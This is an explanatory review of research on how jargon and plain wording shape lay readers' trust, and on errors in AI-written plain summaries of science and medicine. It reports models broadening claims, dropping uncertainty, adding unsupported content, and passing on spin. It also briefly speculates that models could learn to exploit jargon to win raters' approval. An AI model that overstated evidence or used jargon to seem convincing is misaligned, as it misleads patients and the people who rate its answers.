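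People might also learn something from the jargon. To rule this out, Cruz and Lombrozo scrambled the letters of the technical terms, turning "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis". Participants still found circular explanations more satisfying with these invented words than without them, and they saw fewer gaps. The same thing happened when 1,012 people read the explanations in fake social media posts. This comes close to the test that Jarrett wanted, because a meaningless word cannot be relevant evidence.

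However, the invented words seem to have been less effective than real ones. They raised satisfaction by about 0.42 points in the first of these experiments and 0.29 in the social media posts, compared with 0.80 for real jargon. The experiments differed in other ways, but some real jargon probably gives lay readers a hint of its meaning. Cruz and Lombrozo suspected this, and dropped the word "repair" from "base excision repair" for the social media posts.

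### The case for plain language and its limits

People without training could tell that something was missing from a circular explanation when it contained no jargon. This is the best experimental evidence for using plain language. The published coefficients from a later experiment in the series, with 1,026 people, imply that people initially rated complete explanations about 1.4 points above circular ones when both were plain, but only about 0.7 points above them when both contained jargon. People may have preferred complete explanations partly because they were longer. But the complete explanations were also much longer when both contained jargon, so length does not readily explain why the difference halved.

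But Cruz and Lombrozo varied how complete the explanations were, not whether they were true. Circular and complete explanations can each be right or wrong. The advice to avoid fat with pancreatic cancer is wrong, but its plain explanation has no obvious gap, so it resembles the complete explanations in the study, which people found more satisfying in plain words than in jargon. Plain language might therefore make the patient's brother like the bad advice more.

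The experiments also compared explanations with and without jargon, but didn't test explanations with the jargon translated into plain language. The plain circular explanation of the candy simply left out the colliding leptons. If it had said "tiny electric particles bump into each other" instead, readers might have assumed that this filled the gap just as well, as Weisberg and colleagues' result with "brain scans" and "fMRI scans" suggests. Plain language probably exposes an empty explanation only if the writer cuts the empty parts instead of translating them.

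Cruz and Lombrozo say that they cannot confidently generalise from their few topics to science as a whole. They chose topics that most participants would know little about, which suits the study of novice evaluators, but the differences between findings in Väth and colleagues' data are a reason to test many more topics.

### Two ways to make jargon less impressive

The experiment with 1,026 people also tested a remedy. Participants rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. For the candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. The answer was in the complete explanation but not in the circular one. After participants answered, the advantage jargon gave circular explanations fell from roughly 0.95 points to 0.55.

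This result is less encouraging than it looks, because the question also made people see more gaps in the complete explanations. Going by the published coefficients, satisfaction fell by a little over 0.2 points for both circular and complete explanations that contained jargon, so people became hardly any better at telling them apart. The question mainly made jargon less impressive. That would still help someone choosing between a circular explanation with jargon and a complete one in plain words, since the complete explanation's lead in satisfaction grew from about 0.47 points to 0.65.

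In the other test, 512 people read four circular explanations, two with jargon and two without, and then tried to explain the same things in their own words. Satisfaction with the explanations with jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose by 0.13. Satisfaction fell only for the explanations that jargon had made look better than they were, whereas in the experiments on zippers and snow, trying to explain one thing made people doubt their understanding of almost everything. But participants seem to have given their second ratings from memory, and no group simply waited before rating again, so the ratings of the two kinds of explanation may have moved closer together because people forgot the exact wording.

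Participants in this test also predicted how highly other people would rate their explanations. They expected higher ratings after reading jargon, but they rarely managed to use it. After the researchers excluded people who had copied text from elsewhere or given up, only 22.3 percent of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. Another 421 people then rated the explanations. They preferred those written after reading jargon to those based on plain texts only when some of the jargon remained.

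Participants underrated their own explanations whatever they had read, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that those who read jargon would overrate theirs. The researchers also tested whether people could tell which of their explanations others would like. Those who failed to reproduce the jargon could not tell before they wrote (a correlation of 0.06), and could do so only slightly afterwards (0.16). Cruz and Lombrozo describe this as better calibration, but they measured it against the opinions of other lay people, who liked jargon too. Nobody checked whether writing an explanation made people better at recognising a correct one.

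### Jargon in misinformation

If people assume that technical words fill gaps in an explanation, those who spread false claims could exploit that assumption. *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* reports that misinformation about COVID-19 was much harder to read than other texts about the disease. The misinformation scored about 11 on the Flesch reading-ease scale and the other texts about 44, with higher scores meaning easier text. One interpretation in the paper is that complex language makes false claims sound expert and hides their flaws. But the score doesn't measure whether anyone believed the texts, and the long words and sentences that lower it are not always jargon.

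Jargon has had mixed effects in experiments on persuasion. Bullock and colleagues found that it made readers more resistant. Huang and Wang (2024) varied the jargon in corrections of false claims about climate change, and found that its effect depended on what readers were trying to do. When the researchers asked people to focus on accuracy, jargon made the corrections more effective. Those readers found the message more credible, thought about it more systematically and felt less angry. When the researchers gave people no particular aim, jargon made the corrections less effective.

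The corrections were true, so it was good that careful readers found the jargon credible. Jargon might also make a false message more credible to them, although Huang and Wang did not test this. People who review AI answers for a living have instructions to focus on accuracy, so they may be more likely to find jargon credible than people who read the same answers casually.

### Jargon as a sign that experts know more

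Cruz and Lombrozo think it can be rational for people to be satisfied by jargon they can't understand. A reader may know that he doesn't understand "base excision repair" but expect that a biologist does, and so treat the phrase as a placeholder for the biologist's knowledge. He can then learn even from an otherwise empty explanation that the subject is complicated, or that there is some underlying cause to ask about.

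In their first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. This is the reverse of the easiness effect, and it suggests that jargon might prompt the brother to ring the nurse.

This defence works only if the jargon reflects real knowledge. No biologist or chemist could explain what "dryholysis" is, yet the word made explanations more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo think their results probably depend on people assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant, and that a more sceptical or better-informed public might respond differently. That assumption is reasonable for a textbook but riskier for an AI answer, because a language model can produce a technical term in the right place without any expert having checked that it belongs there.

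Cruz and Lombrozo also suggest that AI models could learn to exploit people's response to jargon. Models train on human writing, from which they may learn the cues people use to judge explanations, and they could come to include jargon by default. RLHF could add to the problem if raters prefer the most satisfying explanations. But raters who responded like the participants in these experiments would favour plain words in complete explanations and jargon in circular ones, so jargon would improve a model's ratings most when it had no real explanation.

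## Reading experiments that compare plain and technical versions

Many of the explanations in the jargon experiments were deliberately empty. Someone with a medical question is more likely to find a longer text that gives real reasons for its conclusion. Since 2012, a group of psychologists has studied how the wording of such texts affects lay readers. Their main finding, called the easiness effect, is that readers of an easy text agree more with its claim, trust their own judgment of the claim more, and feel less need to consult an expert.

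### Agreement, confidence and the wish for an expert

In the first two experiments in *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave lay readers short arguments for causal claims about medicine. The difficult versions contained many technical terms, which the easy versions replaced with everyday words. Both dealt with the same complicated question, so readers needed as much expertise to judge one as the other. Readers still found the easy arguments more persuasive, were more confident in their own evaluation of them, and were less inclined to turn to an expert.

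*When science becomes too easy* (2017) tested the effect with published articles. According to Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 German participants read four scenarios in which a friend wanted to know whether a health claim was true, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read an article about each claim. Two articles came from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*, and two from publications for medical professionals. Participants found both kinds credible and believed the claims more after reading either. But they agreed more with the popular articles, felt more confident afterwards, and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Using real articles makes the result more relevant to everyday reading but harder to interpret, because a tabloid uses simpler words than a professional digest and also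 gives less detail.

Most of the group's experiments used made-up claims, so readers could have no prior opinion about them. For their 2021 study, however, Scharrer and colleagues recruited 43 students who firmly believed that people are the main cause of climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words to help a fictitious friend with an essay. Two texts attributed climate change to human activities (methane emissions and the clearing of forests), and two attributed it to natural causes (the sun's activity and the earth's orbit). In each pair, the supporting argument was plain in one text and technical in the other. The claim itself was always in plain words, so the students could tell whether they already believed it. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

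| | Believed claim, plain text | Believed claim, technical text | Disbelieved claim, plain text | Disbelieved claim, technical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

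When students already believed a claim, plain wording made them find the author more credible, trust their own judgment more and want an expert less. When they disbelieved it, wording made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that difficult words and claims that contradict readers' beliefs both remind them how little they know. The plain version of the advice about fat would give the patient's brother neither reminder, because it agrees with what he has always heard.

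The agreement ratings fit this account less well. Students' agreement with the believed claims rose by 0.05 points after a plain text and fell by 0.51 after a technical one. Their agreement with the disbelieved claims rose by 0.53 after a plain text and by 0.07 after a technical one. The change in agreement was therefore about half a point more positive after a plain text, whether or not students believed the claim.

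For the believed claims, most of that advantage came from technical wording putting readers off. The students' letters to the friend support this. In more than a third of the letters about technical texts, students mentioned that the text was hard to follow, but they mentioned clarity in only 7 to 14 percent of the letters about plain texts. Readers seem to expect clear writing and to judge a text more harshly when it is unclear.

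Plain wording can also make people reject a claim more firmly. Scharrer and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael (2017) in which simple language raised people's ratings of policies that fitted their political beliefs and lowered their ratings of policies that opposed them. One possible reason is that the complex versions made it harder to see what the policy was.

### Warnings and a lesson about the effect

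If an easy text makes readers forget how complicated a subject is, a reminder might restore their caution. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), a study from the University of Cologne, reviews several attempts by Scharrer's group to provide one:

- Presenting a claim as disputed (2013) weakened the effect of easy wording on agreement and on readers' trust in their own decisions. It did not weaken the effect on credibility or on the wish to consult an expert.
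- Telling readers that the topic was complex (2014) reduced the easiness effect only in part.
- Attributing the text to a source that was obviously not credible (2019) did not remove the effect.
- Labels warning that independent fact-checkers disputed the content (2022) made readers agree less, find the text less credible and want an expert more. Easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones, with or without a label.

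The labels may still be worth having, since the claims in the 2022 experiment were false and the labels made people more sceptical of them. But a label doesn't cancel the advantage a false claim gets from being easy to read.

The Cologne researchers tried teaching people about the easiness effect. They made animated videos, about two minutes long, summarising four published studies in social and political psychology. One version of each video used the study's academic abstract as its script, and the other used a plain-language summary. The pictures differed too, because the academic videos illustrated statistical methods that the plain ones left out. The 179 participants, all university students not studying psychology, each watched four videos that were either all academic or all plain. Before that, 77 of them watched a four-and-a-half-minute animation that explained the effect, its causes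 and dangers, and how to counteract it.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Plain videos | Academic videos | With the lesson | Without the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I find this summary comprehensible" | 5.68 | 5.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Trustworthiness of the summary | 5.16 | 4.56 | 4.75 | 4.90 |
| Ability to judge whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| Ability to decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3.03 |

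Students who watched the plain videos found them easier to understand and more trustworthy, and felt better able to judge the study. They were not significantly more ready to decide without further information. The lesson did not significantly affect any of the three judgments or reduce the difference between plain and academic videos.

These results don't rule out teaching as a solution. The students watched the lesson at home without supervision, and it was short and gave them nothing to practise. The researchers point out that videos of about half an hour have reduced other biases. The study was also too small to reliably detect a slight benefit.

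The easiness effect can be modest. Plain videos made students somewhat more confident in their ability to judge the study, but their average confidence stayed below the middle of the scale. Nobody tested whether the students had understood the videos, so some of their extra confidence may have been deserved.

### What readers gain from plain versions

Plain versions could be worth some extra confidence if they improve understanding. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) found that they did. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks scientists to write a short lay summary of each paper, and Markowitz had GPT-4 write new ones from the papers' abstracts, using more common words. In one experiment, 274 people judged the scientists behind the AI summaries to be more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent, than those behind the original summaries. In another, people who read the AI summaries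 understood the research better and described it in more detail in their own words.

For the credibility experiment, Markowitz chose the five pairs of summaries whose vocabulary differed most, so a typical pair might produce a smaller effect. The AI summaries were simpler than the scientists' own but still hard to read. Across 800 papers, they averaged about 18 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, compared with 13 for the scientists' summaries and about 65 for plain English.

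In *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024), plain summaries of 15 well-known US Supreme Court decisions did reach a readability score of 65. GPT-4 wrote them for a seventh-grade reading level, and a legal professional checked them. The researchers then gave 120 people, half of them without a college degree, five passages each. Each passage was either an AI summary or a professionally written summary from the legal website Justia. The Justia summaries scored about 30.

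Readers of the AI summaries correctly identified which side the court had favoured about 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The average across both kinds of summary was 74 percent, so readers of the Justia summaries must have done worse. People also found the AI summaries clearer and were more willing to share them with a friend, especially if they had no college degree.

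Knowing what a court decided is different from judging whether it decided well. Ash and colleagues told GPT-4 to write persuasively in favour of the court's reasoning, because earlier drafts had added counterarguments that were not in the majority opinion. The resulting summaries were one-sided, arguing only for the court's decision. That may be a faithful way to report a majority opinion, but readers who understood the ruling better had also read a simpler case for agreeing with it. The researchers did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's mind and left that question for later work.

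The benefit of plain wording also depends on what the reader already knows. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with about 200 people each, using ten research papers that had been popular on Reddit. People read summaries at three levels of difficulty. The hardest used sentences from the paper itself. A science writer wrote the two easier versions for the first experiment, and language models wrote them for the other two.

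In the first experiment, people who had never heard of a topic rated the easiest version 1.49 points easier to read than the hardest, on a five-point scale. They were also 1.16 points more confident that they understood it. People who knew the topic well rated all three versions about the same, but skipped about 0.7 more of the five sections in the easiest one. This last result is based on only 26 of the 597 readings, because few readers were that familiar with the topic. Across all three experiments, people most often skipped the section on the study's limitations, which an evaluator particularly needs.

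In the first two experiments, the writer or the model could drop details from the easier versions. In the third, August and colleagues told the model to explain every detail. The easiest version kept nearly all of the information but grew to about 1,000 words, twice the length of the hardest. People new to the topic still preferred it, but by smaller margins of 0.36 points for ease and 0.42 for confidence in their understanding. Plain summaries may therefore feel easy largely because they leave things out, although the experiments also had different writers and participants. August and colleagues did not test comprehension, so the confidence ratings cannot show whether people understood more.

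Plain summaries can increase or reduce readers' interest in the original paper. In the third experiment, people new to a topic asked for the paper about 11 percentage points more often after the easiest version than after the hardest. In the first experiment, people with slightly more knowledge asked for it less often after the easiest version. The Cologne researchers found no significant difference in interest in the full paper, but they describe an earlier study by Kerwer and colleagues (2021) in which plain summaries increased it. An easy text may satisfy some readers' curiosity and make others more curious. Readers can also want to read more without feeling that they need an expert's judgment.

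### AI summaries that people like and AI summaries they understand

Readers can give summaries similar ratings even when they learn more from some than from others. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a plain-language summary by a human writer, and had a language model write six more summaries of each abstract. They asked 150 online workers without medical training to rate the summaries and answer multiple-choice questions, which were the same for every summary of a given paper.

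Three standard readability formulas scored the AI summaries as easier to read than the human ones. The workers rated the two kinds about equally for simplicity, coherence and apparent accuracy, though they gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the AI summaries that the model had been told to make simple. They answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries, but the amount they could recall in their own words did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

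The human summaries were also shorter, which may have made the answers easier to find. This result conflicts with Markowitz's, in which people understood the AI summaries better. The difference may be due to the human writers. In Guo and colleagues' study, the human summaries used common words about as often as the AI ones did, but the scientists' summaries in *PNAS* used fewer of them than GPT-4's. How an AI summary compares with a human one probably depends partly on how plainly the human writes.

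*Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information* found a similar gap between how clear readers considered a text and how well they understood it. In the study, 514 online workers read ChatGPT's lay summaries for nine clinical scenarios. For every scenario, at least 89 percent called the summary clear, but the share who understood it correctly was 87.4 percent for one scenario and only 63.0 percent for another. Asking readers only whether the summaries were clear would have missed these misunderstandings.

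Personalising a summary may help readers understand it. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, had 50 lay people read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, the same people asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote each of them a summary based on the conversation. They averaged 9.83 on comprehension questions for the personalised summaries and 9.03 for the expert-written ones. Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 lower.

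The experiment cannot show that personalisation caused the improvement. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped with the later ones, and people had discussed each review with the chatbot before they saw its personalised summary. The results include only people who completed every stage. Of the 83 who finished the first stage, 33 dropped out, so those who remained may have been unusually keen.

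In Chan and colleagues' study, participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including how faithful the summaries seemed to the original. But people who gave higher ratings did not score better on the comprehension questions (all correlations were 0.08 or less in size). Guo and colleagues found that higher ratings went with better scores, but only weakly. Ratings may therefore be a weak sign of understanding, but neither study supports using them in place of a test.

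Personalisation also had drawbacks. In a separate comparison of five models, Chan and colleagues checked the explanations that each model added to summaries against excerpts from the medical literature. The excerpts supported 64 percent of GPT-5.2's added explanations, but only 51 percent when the model received a profile of the reader. An unsupported explanation may still be true, because each check used only five excerpts. One small model, Qwen3-4B, also introduced or strengthened bias about protected groups in 6.5 percent of its summaries when the reader's profile was written as a life story. GPT-5.2 never did this in the tests.

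The comprehension questions would not have revealed these problems because they covered the aims and results of the original review. A reader could answer all of them correctly and still believe a wrong explanation that the model had added.

### Why jargon impresses some readers and puts off others

Most of the apparent conflict between the easiness effect and the finding that jargon makes explanations more satisfying comes from differences in the kind of explanation researchers used, how they changed the wording and what they asked readers.

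| Explanation | Change in wording | What readers rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular (Cruz and Lombrozo) | Jargon added, or swapped for plain words | Satisfaction | Higher with jargon |
| Complete (Cruz and Lombrozo) | Jargon added | Satisfaction | About the same |
| Complete (Cruz and Lombrozo) | Jargon swapped for plain words | Satisfaction | Lower with jargon |
| Argument with supporting reasons (Scharrer and colleagues) | Jargon swapped for plain words | Agreement | Lower with jargon |
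| Any of these | Jargon added or swapped | Wish to consult an expert | Usually higher with jargon |

Scharrer's group used arguments that already gave a mechanism, so they left no obvious gap for jargon to seem to fill. The results match what Cruz and Lombrozo found for complete explanations. The two lines of research mostly agree that technical wording increases readers' wish to consult an expert, whether or not it also impresses them. The clearest exception is the students who disbelieved a claim about the climate, since wording did not change how much they wanted to consult one.

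Satisfaction differs from agreement, since someone could find a circular explanation with jargon satisfying without believing it any more than before. No experiment described here has measured both while varying how complete an explanation is and whether it contains jargon.

Some texts also gain credibility from looking scientific. The Cologne researchers describe work by Thomm and Bromme (2011), who found that readers considered texts more credible when they included references and details of method. Jonas and colleagues (2023) directly compared scientific features with easy wording and found that only the scientific features made summaries more credible. References show that research exists without making the main argument harder to read, so a text can benefit from both references and plain wording. An AI system can also add references to a plain answer, whether or not they support it.

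### True claims and false ones

The main limit on what the easiness effect can show about novice evaluators is that agreeing more with a claim is not a mistake if the claim is true. Many of the experiments used made-up claims, so readers' judgments could not be checked for accuracy. The Cologne videos summarised real studies, so students' extra trust in the plain versions may have made their judgments better.

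The 2022 experiment on warning labels gives the clearest evidence that plain wording can mislead, because readers found the easy versions of its false claims more persuasive. But plain wording may raise agreement with true claims just as much, so an experiment would need both true and false claims to show that plain wording makes readers worse at telling them apart.

The 2021 climate study included both true and false claims, although it was not designed to test whether plain wording affects how well readers tell them apart. The two claims that human activity is to blame reflect the scientific consensus, and the two that the sun and the earth's orbit are to blame contradict it. Before reading, students agreed more with the true claims than with the false ones. The gap was 2.95 points for the claims they would read about in plain language and 2.42 for those they would read about in technical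 language. Reading a one-sided text narrowed the gap by 0.48 points if the text was plain and by 0.58 if it was technical. On this measure, plain wording did not make students noticeably worse at telling true claims from false ones.

On the other measures, readers did better with plain texts. They rated the writers of true plain texts 2.14 points more credible than the writers of false ones, but with technical texts the difference was only 0.93. After plain texts, they also wanted an expert more when the claim was false, which is when an expert would be most useful. After technical texts, they wanted one slightly more when the claim was true.

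This is encouraging only because the students' beliefs were correct. They already believed every true claim in the study, so they could have judged all four texts by their opinions alone. Plain wording may just have made this easier. If the same pattern holds for people whose beliefs are wrong, such as the brother, they would find the writer of a plainly worded false claim they already believed the most credible of all, and would be least inclined to consult an expert about it.

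## What is lost when technical texts are simplified

Experiments on simplified texts usually try to change the wording but keep the content. In practice, writers and AI systems that simplify a document often change both. Simplification loss is the content that disappears, such as conditions, uncertainty or steps of reasoning. Researchers look for it by comparing the simplified text with the original, which doesn't require questioning readers.

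The trial in this table is invented. Each version is simpler than the one above it.

| | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Among 240 adults over 60 with knee arthritis, those who took drug X and had physiotherapy rated their pain 0.8 points lower on a 10-point scale after 12 weeks than those who took a placebo and had physiotherapy (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.5). | |
| Step 1 | Adults over 60 with knee arthritis had 0.8 points less pain out of 10 with drug X and physiotherapy than with a dummy pill and physiotherapy. | The uncertainty |
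| Step 2 | Adults over 60 with knee arthritis had less pain after taking drug X. | The size of the effect and the comparison group |
| Step 3 | Drug X relieves knee pain. | The population |

The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, here from almost nothing to a useful improvement. Without it, 0.8 looks like a settled figure. The second step does more harm because it drops the comparison with placebo. Pain may have fallen in both groups because of the physiotherapy, and the sentence would still be true if the placebo group had improved just as much. Every version up to this point is true, but the third step extends the result to anyone whose knee hurts, including a teenager with a torn ligament.

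### AI summaries that claim more than the original

The third step also turns a past result into a general statement in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten AI models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many of them it applied to, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

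One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the weekly dose, the placebo and the 26-week period, and added the word "safe".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 abstracts had them. It covers the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested both with a simple request for a summary and with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

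| | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Every model here except Claude did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, but they tried only one wording. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may be partly responsible, because raters may prefer confident answers that seem to apply widely.

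Experts had also written digests of the 100 full articles for doctors, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These digests were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion (the number of texts with one divided by the number without) were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the digests. University press officers, who have reasons to promote a result, might not have done as well as these experts.

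The measure is strict enough that changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening a claim, though many readers would take the two to mean the same thing. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether other evidence justified the broader claims. Their figures show how often models broadened a claim, including some changes that would not mislead anyone.

### Newer models and lost uncertainty

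Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, but on the narrower question of whether rewriting a sentence changes how certain it sounds. In one example, a radiologist wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic lung disease. A small model paraphrased this without the uncertainty, attributing the space to the disease.

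The models rewrote 397 scientific findings as they might appear in *The New York Times*, and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Its judgments agreed with the average human judgment better than a typical individual rater's did, although the human raters often disagreed with one another. The table gives the percentage of sentences that changed, for the most capable model tested from each of three companies. The "less certain" figures are the reported totals minus the increases.

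| | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

The models usually raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 made news versions less certain twice as often as more certain. Journalists who reported the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9 percent of cases. That comparison is rough because the journalists were writing real stories, with aims and context that the models didn't have.

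Plain language itself may not be the main cause of changes in certainty. Five smaller models also simplified the radiology sentences for patients, and four of them changed the certainty less often than when they paraphrased the same sentences. But with the scientific findings, all five changed the certainty more often when imitating a newspaper than when paraphrasing.

In this study, the five models were more faithful when told to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Even so, 41.9 percent of sentences in the news versions still changed, down from 64.3 percent. The instructions also made increases and decreases about equally common. They may have worked better than Peters and Chin-Yee's request because they specified what to preserve.

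The two studies disagree on whether it also helps to set a model's "temperature" to zero, which minimises variation in its wording. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at zero, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. Rewriting a text repeatedly is also risky, since Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 percent of radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five.

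Models may broaden claims partly because they rate broad claims more highly than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models gave unqualified general statements higher ratings than either lay people or experts did, and ChatGPT-5, unlike people, preferred them for reporting science. GPT-5 also overstated evidence when answering clinical questions in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms, it stated that no randomised trials existed but still answered "yes" instead of the correct "no evidence".

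Other results are more favourable. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with experts at summarising a consensus on knee rehabilitation, and found no significant differences between the prompting strategies and the experts. But these were summaries of one consensus for clinicians, so they are weak evidence about plain language.

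### Whether simpler means less accurate

Early plain summaries by AI also contained many false statements. In *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had three models write plain summaries of 115 medical trials. Two senior medical students rated from 1 to 4 how accurately each summary described the population, treatment, comparison group, outcome and result.

Alpaca, which mostly copied and deleted text, had the highest accuracy score, 3.53, but by a standard readability formula its summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts. GPT-4's summaries were almost three school grades easier and scored 3.33 for accuracy. At least one false addition appeared in 31.3 percent of GPT-4's summaries, compared with 7.0 percent of Alpaca's. Llama-2 simplified about as much as GPT-4, but its accuracy score was lower and more of its summaries contained false additions. Joseph and colleagues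 concluded that there is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but they compared only three models, which differed in many ways besides how much they simplified.

GPT-4 described treatments and outcomes better than populations and comparison groups. In one trial, some participants received general advice about healthy eating and others received personalised advice, which for some included a test for a gene linked to heart health. GPT-4's summary left out the group that got general advice and reported only that people with the risk gene ate no more folate, a vitamin, than people without it. Readers could not learn whether personalised advice had worked better than general advice.

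Later systems came much closer to human writers. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 2023 and 2024 for systems that rewrite medical abstracts for the public. In 2023, expert science writers judged the results without knowing which ones people had written. The best system scored 97.65 out of 100 for accuracy, which covered completeness and faithfulness to the abstract. The four human writers averaged 96.21, and only one beat the system. The system scored slightly below the human average for simplicity (91.51 against 93.56), mainly because it left more long sentences unsplit and more technical terms unexplained.

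The competition's rules probably led to fewer omissions than a free summary would have, because systems had to rewrite each abstract sentence by sentence and could not merge sentences. The judges checked accuracy on only three sentences per abstract that year.

In 2024 the evaluators checked every sentence of 400 abstracts. Across all the systems and abstracts, accuracy and simplicity were not strongly related, although the scores of two systems suggest a trade-off. One from the University of Amsterdam scored 97.72 for accuracy but only 48.81 for simplicity, while another team's scored 93.07 and 92.32. Ondov and colleagues warn that even the best systems made mistakes and that large, convincing fabrications still occurred. Readers who have learned to trust a system that is usually right may be less likely to catch them.

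### What experts put back, and what readability scores miss

Experts' corrections to simplified texts show which losses they care about. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026), GPT-4o-mini simplified summaries of computer-science papers. Readers from other technical fields mostly preferred its versions, and computer scientists then corrected 47 of them. In one, the model had changed "computational lexicon" to "computer-based dictionary", and the computer scientists changed it back. The original also said the dictionary's entries were "not suitable" for generating sentences directly. The model softened this to "not easy", and the computer scientists restored the stronger claim.

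By the usual readability formulas, these corrections made the texts worse. The uncorrected versions scored at a school grade level of 12.1 and the corrected ones at 13.0. The Flesch-Kincaid formula behind these figures uses only two quantities:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Drug X relieves knee pain" has five words and six syllables, so it scores about 0.5, easier than a first-grade text. "Drug X worsens knee pain" gets the same score. Short words and sentences improve the score whether or not the text is true, and the formula doesn't measure whether the text explains a long word that the reader needs.

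A grade-level score also ignores a text's total length. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, asked five models for very short summaries of biomedical papers. The summaries' average grade levels ranged from 18 to 24, while the original abstracts averaged 16. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models used too much jargon. Even so, a reader might find one dense sentence less effort than a whole abstract. Im and Färber did not ask their target readers to judge the corrected versions, so it is unknown whether the restored terms made the texts harder to understand.

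### Spin that survives simplification

An AI system can also pass on a misleading impression from the original text, even when it simplifies that text faithfully. Medical researchers call it spin when a report makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts of cancer trials. The trials had not shown a significant benefit on their main outcomes, but the abstracts' wording suggested success. An earlier research team had paired each abstract with a neutral rewrite.

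In one trial, the time before the cancer progressed did not differ significantly between treatment A and its comparator. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favoured it. The neutral version concluded that treatment A was "not more effective" and reported an outcome the original had left out, on which the treatments also did not differ significantly.

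Yun and colleagues had 22 models turn the spun and neutral versions of every abstract into summaries a fifth-grader could read. Three models then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than summaries of the neutral ones, depending on the rating model. The gap was about as large for the technical abstracts, so simplifying clearly didn't remove the spin, but it is unclear whether it made the spin stronger.

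No lay readers rated these summaries, and the models may be poor substitutes for them. In the earlier study, cancer specialists who read the same technical abstracts rated the spun versions only 0.71 points higher, so models seem easier to sway than experts, though lay readers might be too.

The models could often detect spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97 percent of the abstracts as spun or neutral. Asking models to check for spin before rating a treatment cut the average gap in their ratings of the technical abstracts from 3.38 points to 1.14. Yun and colleagues did not test whether the same step would produce more neutral plain summaries.

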